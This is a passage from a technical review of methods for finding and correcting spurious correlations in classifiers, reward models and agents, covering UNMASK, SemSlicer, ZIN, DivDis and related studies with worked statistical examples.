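The models that write and score the descriptions have learned associations of their own. When Kim and colleagues used CLIP to classify Waterbirds without further training, its accuracy was 72.7% on average and 50.3% on the worst group. CLIP can still recognise a forest well enough to score the keyword "forest". The risk is greater for C2B, which could search for "a waterbird in a forest" and retrieve images of landbirds. If the classifier then correctly labelled them as landbirds, C2B would count this as a mistake and report a bias that does not exist.

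Kim and colleagues checked whether their keywords depended on the choice of model. All five captioning models produced "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", though "rainforest" and "lake" came from only one. Four scoring models ranked the keywords similarly. The shared keywords are therefore unlikely to result from a quirk of one model, but models trained on similar web data could share an association. Kim and colleagues advise users not to rely fully on the captions and say that human judges remain essential.

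Parent and colleagues offer a mathematical reply. Suppose the captioning model mentions an element in a fraction α of the images that contain it and in a fraction β of those that don't. The expected difference is then

Δ_observed = (α − β) · Δ_true.

The association keeps its direction as long as α is greater than β. If α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a forest that is present in 60% of the top results and 40% of the collection is mentioned in the captions of 46% and 34%, respectively. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 12 but stays positive.

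The proof assumes that α and β are the same in the top results as in the whole collection, which may not hold when the captioning model and the ranking model have similar biases. Suppose forests appear in 40% of the top results and 40% of the collection, but the captioning model mentions 80% of them in the top results and 60% overall. With β = 0.1, the captions would mention a forest in 38% of the top results and 30% of the collection. SPELUNKA could then report an association of eight percentage points where there is none.

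The guarantee is also weak for small samples. For the top 100 of 2,000 images, the formula guarantees the direction of a difference with 95% confidence only when the expected difference exceeds about 15 points, while Parent and colleagues report differences as small as 5 points. Their resampling can support smaller differences, but it does not correct the captioning model's consistent errors.

### Proposals limited to what seems plausible

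C2B can test only the attributes that its language model proposes. An earlier method, HiBug, also asks a language model for possible biases without showing it any text from the data, and Ghosh and colleagues criticise the resulting keywords as superficial. LADDER reduces the problem by first retrieving sentences that reflect the classifier's mistakes. But the language model still decides which attributes in those sentences to test, and its knowledge affects the result. When Ghosh and colleagues compared several language models, GPT-4o and Gemini led to the best repairs on medical images.

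Guimard and colleagues argue that a fixed list of biases would not suit every task, and that users can replace the language model with stronger ones as they appear. A stronger model would probably propose more of the correlations that researchers have already described, such as the one between chest tubes and collapsed lungs. But it would be unlikely to propose a mark that one hospital happened to put on its X-rays, because the task description does not mention it.

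Success on well-known datasets may therefore overstate how well these proposals would work on new data. Researchers have written about hair colour and gender in CelebA for years, so a language model's training data may have included descriptions of the correlation. Bias-to-Text and SPELUNKA avoid this limit because they take their words from captions of the images. An implausible feature can appear in their results if it occurs often enough in the captioning model's output.

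## How can a suggested correlation be checked?

A description such as "waterbirds in forests" is only a hypothesis about a classifier, whether a person or a language model wrote it. It can stand for three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The feature correlates with the label in the data. | Most waterbirds in the training set are on water. | Counts of the examples |
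| The model does worse where the correlation breaks. | The classifier misses more waterbirds in forests than on water. | Accuracy on a fair sample of waterbirds in forests |
| The model uses the feature. | The same bird gets a different label on a different background. | A test that changes only the background |

The counts don't involve the model, and its lower accuracy can have a cause other than the correlation. For instance, photographs taken in forests might be darker, and the darkness might hide the bird. Changing the background of a single photograph rules this out if the edit leaves the bird and the light unchanged.

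### Do people describe slices correctly?

Slice discovery assumes that people can look at a group of failures and see what is wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computing students. The model recognised everyday objects in photographs, and its mistakes were objects it missed. Domino and PlaneSpot, which group images by appearance and error, supplied 20 slices each, and another 20 sets contained random mistakes. Each student looked at 12 of the 60 sets without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, the student described one group of images on which the model seemed to do badly. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each set.

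To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find images of the same object that resembled the description, then picked out up to 40 that matched it. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical images of the object. They could check only 136 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each of the other 44.

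| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Hypotheses from Domino's slices were correct significantly more often than those from random mistakes, but the difference for PlaneSpot was not statistically significant. Slices from both methods had significantly more matching images than the random sets.

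The students' descriptions fitted PlaneSpot's slices as well as Domino's, but the descriptions of PlaneSpot's slices were correct less often. Across the two methods, the number of images that matched a description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for sets of images on which the model makes many errors. As Plumb and colleagues had warned, a slice can then include the images from a group that the model gets wrong and leave out the ones it gets right. A description may fit every image in such a slice even though the model's error rate on the whole group is not unusually high.

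The students also described the same slices differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three disagreed on 30%. The same images might therefore suggest a different description to another analyst.

The share of correct hypotheses also depends on how the researchers found the matching images. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the images most similar to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. The share of correct hypotheses fell from 51% to 37% when Johnson and colleagues compared each group with the whole class instead of the 100 typical images, and rose to 68% when they retrieved matches another way. Domino came first and the random mistakes last every time, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

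### Collecting the whole category

Semantic slicing collects every example in a dataset that fits a description, including those the model gets right, instead of relying on a few best matches. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool that does this for text.

Suppose a developer notices that a toxicity classifier has flagged several harmless comments about Muslims. SemSlicer turns the word "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question: is this text related to Muslims? In one version, a strong language model labels eight sample comments, and a smaller model uses them as examples to label the whole dataset. The developer can then compare the classifier's accuracy on the selected comments with its accuracy on the rest.

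A keyword search would miss many relevant examples. In a set of hotel reviews, only 5.9% of those about location contained the word "location". Yang and colleagues read 30% of these reviews to write a better search pattern, but it still found only 65%. They estimate that searching 6,000 comments for one category costs at most $9.56 with SemSlicer, compared with $432 for paid annotators.

A test of SemSlicer used 26 categories with known members and scored the results by F1, which combines the share of selected examples that belong to the category with the share of the category that was found. The best version averaged 75.9%, but its scores ranged from 96.5% for hate-speech test sentences about trans people to 10.9% for comments about men. The selections still revealed all seven categories on which the tested models did significantly worse, with one false alarm.

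Wrongly selected examples usually make a real gap look smaller. If accuracy is 60% on comments about Muslims and 90% elsewhere, and half of the selected comments are irrelevant, the measured accuracy on the selected comments is 75%. But selection errors can also create a gap. In the false alarm, which concerned hate-speech test sentences about gay people, accuracy was 70.6% on the true category and 63.8% on the selected one. Reading a sample of the selected texts would help catch such errors.

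### Patterns that a computer can test

Semantic slicing starts with a suspected correlation. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) generates suspected correlations automatically, then tests all three claims. Its main task was MultiNLI, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

UNMASK gives a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asks for surface patterns that might be misleading. For each pattern, the language model writes a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One line checks whether the second sentence contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never" or "didn't". The language model proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 examples, and 172 remained after UNMASK repaired faulty code and removed duplicates.

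UNMASK then counts how often each pattern occurs with each label. The published percentages for negation words imply roughly these counts in the 1,500 examples held back for validation:

| | Contradiction | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the second sentence | 158 | 139 | 297 |
| No negation word | 342 | 861 | 1,203 |
| Total | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The odds of a negation word are 158/342 = 0.46 in contradictions and 139/861 = 0.16 in other examples, which gives an odds ratio of 2.86. If negation were unrelated to the label, one third of the 297 examples with a negation word, or 99, should be contradictions.

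Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference this large arising by chance. With the row and column totals fixed, the probability of exactly a contradictions among the 297 examples is

C(500, a) · C(1000, 297 − a) / C(1500, 297),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding this up for every a from 158 upwards gives the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one. Since 158 is about eight standard deviations above 99, the probability is practically zero.

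The result is less certain for a rare pattern. The highest odds ratio, about 10, belonged to pairs with a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second. The percentages imply that only six validation examples had this pattern, five of them contradictions. If each had a one-in-three chance of being a contradiction, the probability of at least five would be

6 × (1/3)⁵ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁶ = 13/729, or about 0.018.

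### Testing hundreds of patterns at once

A probability of 0.018 is weaker evidence when it comes from one of 516 tests, the number needed to check 172 patterns against three labels, than when it comes from a single test. Even if none of the patterns were related to the labels, about nine of the 516 tests would give a probability of 0.018 or lower by chance, and about 26 would reach the usual cutoff of 0.05.

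UNMASK handles this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

pₖ ≤ 0.05 × k/m,

and accepts the first k findings. With 516 tests, the fortieth-smallest probability would pass if it were at most 0.05 × 40/516 = 0.0039. Ravuru and Srivastava report that the largest probability to pass was 0.00399. At that level, 516 tests of unrelated patterns would produce only about two false findings.

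UNMASK applies this procedure to 70% of the examples and then tests the surviving patterns on the other 30%. It also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts. It then groups patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the ten best. These steps make coincidental patterns less likely to survive, but they don't show whether any classifier uses the patterns that remain.

### Editing the pattern out

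UNMASK next tests a trained classifier on examples where a pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. It checks whether the classifier gives that label more often than when the pattern is absent. All ten patterns passed this check for two classifiers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

For the final test, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern's code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model judges the label without being told what it should be. The first model revises rejected edits using feedback. UNMASK counts a pattern as used by the classifier if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

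Nine of the ten patterns passed with BERT, but only six passed with RoBERTa. The table shows four of the patterns. The drops in the table appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's drops were below three points for the patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Average drop (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Second sentence follows | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
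| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

Counts alone cannot show which patterns a classifier uses. BERT and RoBERTa learned from data with the same correlations but differed in which patterns they used. The screening did not reveal this difference, since all ten patterns passed it for both classifiers.

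Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses the pattern. That is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it. With only 27 edited examples, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, and the average drop was larger than for two patterns that passed. The test therefore did not settle whether BERT uses this pattern.

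On two collections of film reviews, UNMASK found strong correlations between sentiment words and labels, but removing the words hardly changed BERT's predictions. UNMASK classified none of the 13 patterns tested as used by BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because words such as "excellent" express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. But every edit had to leave the review just as positive or negative, so other words still carried the sentiment. The result suggests that BERT did not depend on particular words, though it may still have used them.

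### Using the patterns for repair

The code for each pattern can also supply group labels. On CivilComments, the toxic-comment task, UNMASK found ten patterns without using annotations of the groups mentioned. Six of the patterns contained identity terms, which together covered six of the eight annotated identities, all except "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained only the last layer of each classifier on data balanced by these patterns.

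Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study reached 70.1% with the same kind of retraining, using hand-labelled groups. The edit test contributed little to these gains. For BERT, using only the nine patterns that passed a stricter version of the test gave 71.8%, while using all ten gave 70.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. RoBERTa did no better with the nine than with all ten.

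### Correlations in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery steps on RewardBench2, a collection of chosen and rejected answers for testing reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and training can use those scores as the reward. In one part of the collection, answers longer than 300 words tended to be rejected. In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was strongly associated with chosen answers (odds ratio 22.7). In the part on factual accuracy, section headings were more common in chosen answers. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

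The researchers did not test a reward model, so these results support only the claim about the data. They describe some of the patterns as known biases of reward models, but a benchmark can contain a correlation that a given reward model ignores. Some of the patterns may also be legitimate. The largest odds ratio, 161, was for refusals of prompts involving personal information, where refusing may often be the right answer.

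### Suppressing a concept inside the model

A researcher can also change the model's internal activity instead of its input. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* with an image classifier whose parameters stay fixed. Their method requires correctly labeled images but not group labels.

For each class, they cut the images that the model assigns to it into patches and record the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before its last layer. They then approximate the table of activations A as a product of two smaller tables,

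A ≈ UWᵀ,

with no negative numbers in either. Each column of W is a "concept", a pattern of activation that recurs across patches, and U records how strongly each patch contains it. On Waterbirds, one concept corresponded to sea backgrounds and another to features of the birds.

To find the spurious concepts, the researchers use the model's mistakes. For each misclassified image, they calculate how its activations would have to change to make the correct answer more likely:

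a′ = a − d∇L,

where a is the list of activations, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to them and d is the size of the step. If the model has missed a waterbird on land, this step tends to switch the sea concept on. If it has called a landbird on water a waterbird, the step tends to switch the concept off. Concepts for the bird itself should show this pattern less strongly.

A concept's score is the average of how often the step adds it to missed members of the class and how often the step removes it from images wrongly assigned to the class. For example, if the step adds "sea" to 14 of 20 missed waterbirds and removes it from 6 of 10 landbirds that the model called waterbirds, the score is (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.55. The researchers then subtract the high-scoring concepts from the activations of every test image, rescale the activations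 to their original overall size, and classify the result with the last layer.

| Worst-group accuracy | Original model | High-scoring concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts is a useful control for whether any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. Random suppression clearly did not have the same effect on Waterbirds, but the CelebA comparison is less certain because the random result has a standard error of 17.9 points.

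The threshold also depends partly on group information. Vitry and colleagues chose it after checking which concepts matched the known backgrounds and colours in Waterbirds and a digit task. They reused it unchanged on CelebA, where the suppressed concepts correlated only weakly with gender and the most typical patches suggested hair shape and length. The intervention showed that these concepts affected the model's answers, but a person still had to work out what they represented.

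The method also needs enough mistakes to calculate the scores. Vitry and colleagues warn that one concept can mix spurious and relevant features, in which case suppressing it removes both.

### What an edit can prove

An edit can show that a model uses a feature, but only if nothing else that matters has changed. This is hard to guarantee when a language model rewrites a sentence. In one of UNMASK's examples, the second sentence claims that no temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. The edited version says they "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The sentence still contains a negation, but "cannot" is not on UNMASK's list. The edit also removed three other patterns and deleted the word "all" twice from the first sentence. Any of these differences could explain a change in the classifier's answer.

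Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that removing several patterns together can exaggerate the effect of each one. On CivilComments, edits that removed interjections along with other patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points. When edits removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

An edit can also change the correct label by accident. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the label. For MultiNLI the figure was 45 of 50, and the problems included "never" becoming "rarely". Suppose the correct label changes in 10% of the edits, and the classifier rightly lowers its probability for the old label by 70 percentage points in those cases. The average drop would then be seven points even if the classifier ignored the pattern, which is close to the 7.9 points measured for negation words. The actual effect of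 label changes is probably smaller, because the reviewer described the changes in meaning as subtle. A control edit that rewrites just as much of the sentence but keeps the pattern would help to separate the effect of the pattern from that of label changes.

Simulated environments allow cleaner edits because a program controls every object. Langosco and colleagues could make CoinRun's end wall permeable without changing the rest of the level.

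Even a perfect edit shows only that a classifier depends on a feature, and a person has to decide whether that feature is spurious. Removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect on CivilComments, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 66 points for both classifiers. UNMASK lists these words as a spurious feature alongside identity terms, but an insult is ordinary evidence that a comment is toxic.

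## When do the data not settle which feature is spurious?

Two different processes can produce exactly the same training data, with a different spurious feature in each. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is always possible when someone pools data from several sources without recording each example's source. The paper calls a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, because its relationship to the label is then the same in every source. A spurious feature's relationship to the label can change from source to source.

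### The same data from two processes

Suppose a set of pictures shows circles and squares in red or green. Each picture has the label 0 or 1, and the two labels are equally common. Squares and red usually go with label 1, circles and green with label 0, and a feature "matches" when it points to the correct label. Half of the pictures come from each of two sources. Within a source, shape and colour are independent of each other once the label is fixed. Two stories fit these pictures:

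- In story A, shape is the invariant feature. It matches the label in 80% of the pictures from both sources, while colour matches in 90% from source 1 and 70% from source 2.
- In story B, colour matches in 80% from both sources, while shape matches in 90% from source 1 and 70% from source 2.

In story A, both features match in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the pictures from source 1 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of those from source 2, for an average of 64%. The same method gives the other figures.

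| | Story A, source 1 | Story A, source 2 | Story B, source 1 | Story B, source 2 | Pooled, either story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 72% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Only shape matches | 8% | 24% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Only colour matches | 18% | 14% | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Neither matches | 2% | 6% | 2% | 6% | 4% |

The pooled percentages are the same in both stories, so nobody who sees only the pooled pictures can tell which story is true. More pictures would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between the stories. If an algorithm picks one feature from the pooled data and is right with probability p in story A, it is right with probability 1 − p in story B.

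The general proof uses the fact that a joint probability can be split up in any order:

P(s, y, v) = P(s) · P(y | s) · P(v | y, s),

where s is the spurious feature, y is the label and v is the invariant feature. This describes a process that first draws s, then draws the label with the probability it has given s, and finally draws v given both. The resulting data have the original distribution, but s now causes the label. The general proof doesn't construct separate sources for the new process, as the example with shapes and colours does.

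### Exchanging colour and shape

Lin and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits in two colours. In one version, shape matched the label 75% of the time in both sources, while colour matched it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In the second version, colour matched the label 85% of the time in both sources, while shape matched it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In the test images, the spurious feature (colour in the first version, shape in the second) matched the label only 10% of the time.

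Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) received the sources. It looks for an embedding on which one final classifier is the best for every source. The other methods received only images and labels.

| Method | Given the sources? | Test accuracy, colour spurious | Test accuracy, shape spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
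| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The pooled training data have the same distribution in both versions, so a method that ignores the sources should learn much the same rule each time. In both versions, EIIL, which infers its own environments, relied mainly on shape, while standard training and Learning from Failure relied mainly on colour. Learning from Failure's 74.2% is therefore not evidence that it removed the spurious feature, and standard training scored higher on the same version.

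EIIL did about as well as IRM when colour was spurious, but the experiment shows that its success depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. XRM, which did better when the intended feature was shape than when it was colour, depends on the same kind of assumption.

### When there are no exceptions

The problem is harder still when the correlation is perfect, for example if every picture with label 1 shows a red square and every picture with label 0 shows a green circle. A classifier that uses shape and one that uses colour both get every picture right, so JTT and slice discovery have no errors to work with. Group labels do not help either, because two of the four groups are empty. Even knowing which source each picture came from would not settle the question, since both features always match the label in every source.

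Lin and colleagues describe a related problem for their method, which searches for features whose relationship to the label changes between groups of examples. If the invariant feature alone determines the label, a classifier that also receives the spurious feature can be perfect in every group, so the method can't identify the spurious feature. They expect noise in the data to prevent this in most cases.

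That expectation may be too optimistic for photographs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that in many perception tasks the relevant features are enough to determine the label with high certainty. For example, a clear photograph of a gull leaves little doubt that the bird is a waterbird.

### Underspecification

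D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They contrast this with structural failure, in which a model has to use the spurious feature to do as well as possible on that distribution.

The pictures with 80% matches are a structural case because shape and colour together predict the label better than shape alone. Shape alone leaves an average uncertainty of 0.72 bits about the label, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Adding colour reduces this to 0.54 bits, so standard training favours using both. With a perfect correlation, either feature alone leaves no uncertainty, so which one the network uses depends only on its inductive bias and on chance.

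D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

Chance also affects how strongly a model relies on a spurious feature. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models, all based on BERT, to score how similar two sentences are. For each of many occupations, they compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". For each model, they then correlated the difference between the two scores with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models,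 although all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

Two models trained by the same procedure may therefore differ in how strongly they rely on a shortcut that the training data allow. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing each model for the behaviour required of it, for instance by measuring accuracy within groups or changing one feature of an input. These tests require some idea of which groups or features to examine.

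### Training models to disagree

One way to get such ideas is to train several models that fit the data but give different answers on other inputs. Changing the random seed may not be enough, because every copy can still rely on the simplest feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which adds disagreement between the models to the training objective.

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head has to classify the labelled training data correctly. The heads also receive unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used, and DivDis makes their answers on these images as statistically independent as possible. It minimises

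Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ),

where L(fᵢ) is head i's loss on the labelled data, and I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between the answers of two heads on the unlabelled images. The last term, R(fᵢ), keeps a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled images the same label.

Independence works better here than disagreement. Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of red squares, green squares, red circles and green circles. If one head predicts from shape and the other from colour, they disagree on half of the pictures and their mutual information is zero. If the second head always predicts the opposite of the first, they disagree on every picture but use the same feature, and their mutual information is one bit, the same as if they always agreed.

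Someone then has to choose a head. With DivDis, they can label the few images on which the heads differ most. They can also choose without further labels by looking at heatmaps of the image regions that each head uses.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds whose training set had no exceptions to the link between bird type and background. With two heads and 16 labels for choosing between them, it reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. Two ordinary models combined reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%, since extra labels help little if both models rely on the background.

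DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on pictures that combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, where either the digit or the vehicle predicted the label perfectly. Standard training, JTT and group DRO did no better than guessing. One label was enough to choose between DivDis's two heads. A person could also see from the heatmaps of a single training picture that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

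DivDis still needs examples that break the correlation, though they can be unlabelled. For Waterbirds, they came from the original validation set, which has balanced backgrounds. If all the unlabelled waterbirds were also on water and all the landbirds on land, the heads could become independent only by misclassifying some of those images.

The heads may also miss the intended feature. In another test, each picture combined four smaller images, and each of the four predicted the label perfectly. With four heads, DivDis found a rule that was 99.4% accurate for the easiest image, but its best rule for the hardest reached 53.4%, close to guessing. A model trained directly on the hardest image reached 68.7%. Methods that start from a biased model assume that the intended feature is the hardest to learn, and if it is, this is a serious weakness.

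### What can break the tie?

Deciding which of the two features is spurious requires information or an assumption from outside the pooled data. The table shows what could settle the question in the example with shapes and colours.

| Addition | How it could settle the example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known sources | Only one feature matches the label equally often in both sources. | The spurious correlation is equally strong in every source. |
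| An auxiliary variable, such as date or location | It divides the pictures into groups between which only one feature's match rate changes. | It gives direct information about the label, or is unrelated to the spurious feature. |
| An intervention | Someone repaints a square and checks whether the correct label changes. | Nobody can change one feature alone or determine the new label. |
| A statement of the task | The instructions are to label the shape, whatever its colour. | The instructions are too vague to choose between the features. |
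| An assumption about learning | The feature that a network learns more easily is the spurious one. | The intended feature is easier to learn. |

A counterfactual test shows only which feature a classifier uses. For the intervention in the table, someone has to find out the correct label of the repainted square, for example from the people who define the labels. That label shows which feature the classifier should use.

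Known sources can mislead when the real relationship also varies between them. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give an example in which

y = x₁ + c·x₂ + noise,

where c is +1 in some sources and −1 in others. A third feature, x₃, is only a noisy copy of y. IRM discards both x₂ and x₃, because neither has a stable relationship with y across all sources, even though x₂ is a real cause. If the user knows c for each source and trains separately on the sources that share a value, IRM can keep x₂ and still discard x₃. A similar problem could arise with words that have different connotations in different communities.

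### Conditions for an auxiliary variable

The method in *ZIN* uses auxiliary variables when the sources are unknown. It divides the examples into groups according to a variable Z, such as the date, and trains a classifier with the objective

R + λ Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ*).

Here R is the shared classifier's loss on all the data, Rₖ is its loss in group k, and Rₖ* is the loss of a separate classifier fitted to that group on the same features. If the relationship between a feature and the label changes from group to group, the separate classifiers have lower loss than the shared one, and the penalty grows. ZIN divides the data into groups to maximize the penalty, while training the shared classifier to avoid the features that cause it.

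Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant features under two main conditions, together with some technical assumptions:

1. Once the invariant features are known, no division based on Z gives any further information about the label.
2. For every spurious feature, at least one division based on Z changes its relationship to the label.

In story A, a variable that identified the source would meet both conditions. Shape leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label in either source. Colour leaves 0.72 bits in the pooled data, but 0.47 bits in source 1 and 0.88 in source 2, an average of about 0.68. Knowing the source therefore makes colour more informative about the label but doesn't change how informative shape is. In story B, the same calculation would show that shape is spurious.

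Lin and colleagues also show that both conditions are necessary for ZIN. The label can't serve as Z because it would violate condition 1. A direct cause or effect of the label can't serve as Z either. But condition 1 refers to the invariant features, which the user is trying to find, so choosing Z requires some prior knowledge of how the data arose.

ZIN was tested on recognising smiling in CelebA when smiling was correlated with gender. It did not receive gender labels, but it could use up to seven other attributes, such as youth or eyeglasses. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one attribute, the same as with standard training, and 67.3% with all seven. IRM, which did receive gender labels, reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which a smile can make more visible, so condition 1 probably did not hold exactly.

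Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise types of land cover using satellite data from outside Africa, then tested them on data from Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy when it used location and 62.5% when it used climate, compared with 58.3% for standard training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score for climate to a violation of condition 1, because climate gives direct information about the land cover.

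### Proofs that the real features can be found

Some theorems seem to contradict this impossibility result. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that the features behind people's real preferences can be recovered from data, even if no one has recorded the spurious feature. They assume that a prompt and its answer arise from hidden variables, some of them spurious, and try to recover the non-spurious ones to train a reward model.

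Their first theorem requires a surrogate, an observed variable that represents the spurious feature, such as the length of an answer. The non-spurious variables must be independent of the surrogate, and changing the surrogate must affect the spurious variables in a sufficiently rich way. This is consistent with the theorem in *ZIN* because the surrogate is extra information, and someone must already suspect the feature to choose a surrogate for it. The independence assumption is also strong. If longer answers tend to be more thorough, thoroughness depends on length, so the method would treat thoroughness as spurious even if people value it for its own sake.

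The second theorem requires no surrogate, but it does require scores from several people and a record of who gave each score. It assumes that each person's score is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, plus noise, and that the variables and the people's weights vary enough. Under these assumptions, it shows how to recover the variables that influence everyone's scores. These are the non-spurious variables only if everyone uses all the non-spurious variables and no spurious variable influences everyone.

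For example, if one person scores answers by accuracy, clarity and length, and another by accuracy, clarity and flattery, the shared variables are accuracy and clarity. Knowing who gave each score is like knowing the source of each example, since the spurious variables differ between people. Pooling the scores without recording who gave them would remove that information, so the second theorem doesn't conflict with the theorem in *ZIN* either.

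Ng and colleagues tested only the method that uses a known surrogate. In one experiment, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to answers so that it usually appeared in the better one during training, then varied how often it did during testing. Their reward model's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. The experiment does not show whether the assumptions about several people hold in real preference data. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that if a spurious variable influences everyone, their method can't distinguish it from a real one. For example, if everyone who scored the answers preferred longer ones, the method would treat length as a real preference.

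## What have these methods found in the experience of agents and robots?

To apply these methods to an agent, someone has to decide what counts as an example, a correct label and an error. These choices depend on how the agent learned. Some agents learn from reward, while many robots learn by imitating demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done correctly.

| Classifier | Agent that learns from reward | Robot that learns from demonstrations |
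|---|---|---|
| Example | An episode, or one decision in it | One moment in a demonstration |
| Correct label | The reward | The demonstrated action |
| Error | An episode with little reward | A failed attempt at the task |
| Group | One kind of task, with or without a cue | One task, seen from one camera position |

Using rewards in place of labels loses some information. A label belongs to a single example, but a reward often arrives at the end of an episode and doesn't show which decision led to it. If one of 50 decisions causes an episode to fail, a method like JTT that gives the episode extra weight also gives that weight to the other 49. Episodes can also fail without any spurious correlation, because the task was hard or the robot's grip slipped.

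The agent's behaviour also determines which data it collects. A photograph collection contains the same exceptions whatever the classifier does, but an agent that always takes one route produces no episodes on the others. If an agent enters the left-hand room in 99% of its episodes, a log of 1,000 episodes contains about ten visits to the right-hand room. These exceptions can become even rarer as training strengthens the agent's reliance on the correlation.

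### Needless tool calls

An agent can also follow a spurious cue and still succeed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Spurious Tool Use* with a language model that could call a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from Python.

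In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every factual question and left the mathematics problems unchanged. The cue was either a tag that looked like a reference number from a web index, a tag containing the word "reference", or an instruction to write the final answer between "answer" tags. None of these indicates whether a question needs a search.

The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent's expected reward on a question x is therefore

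P(R = 1 | x) = Σ π(T | x) · P(R = 1 | x, T),

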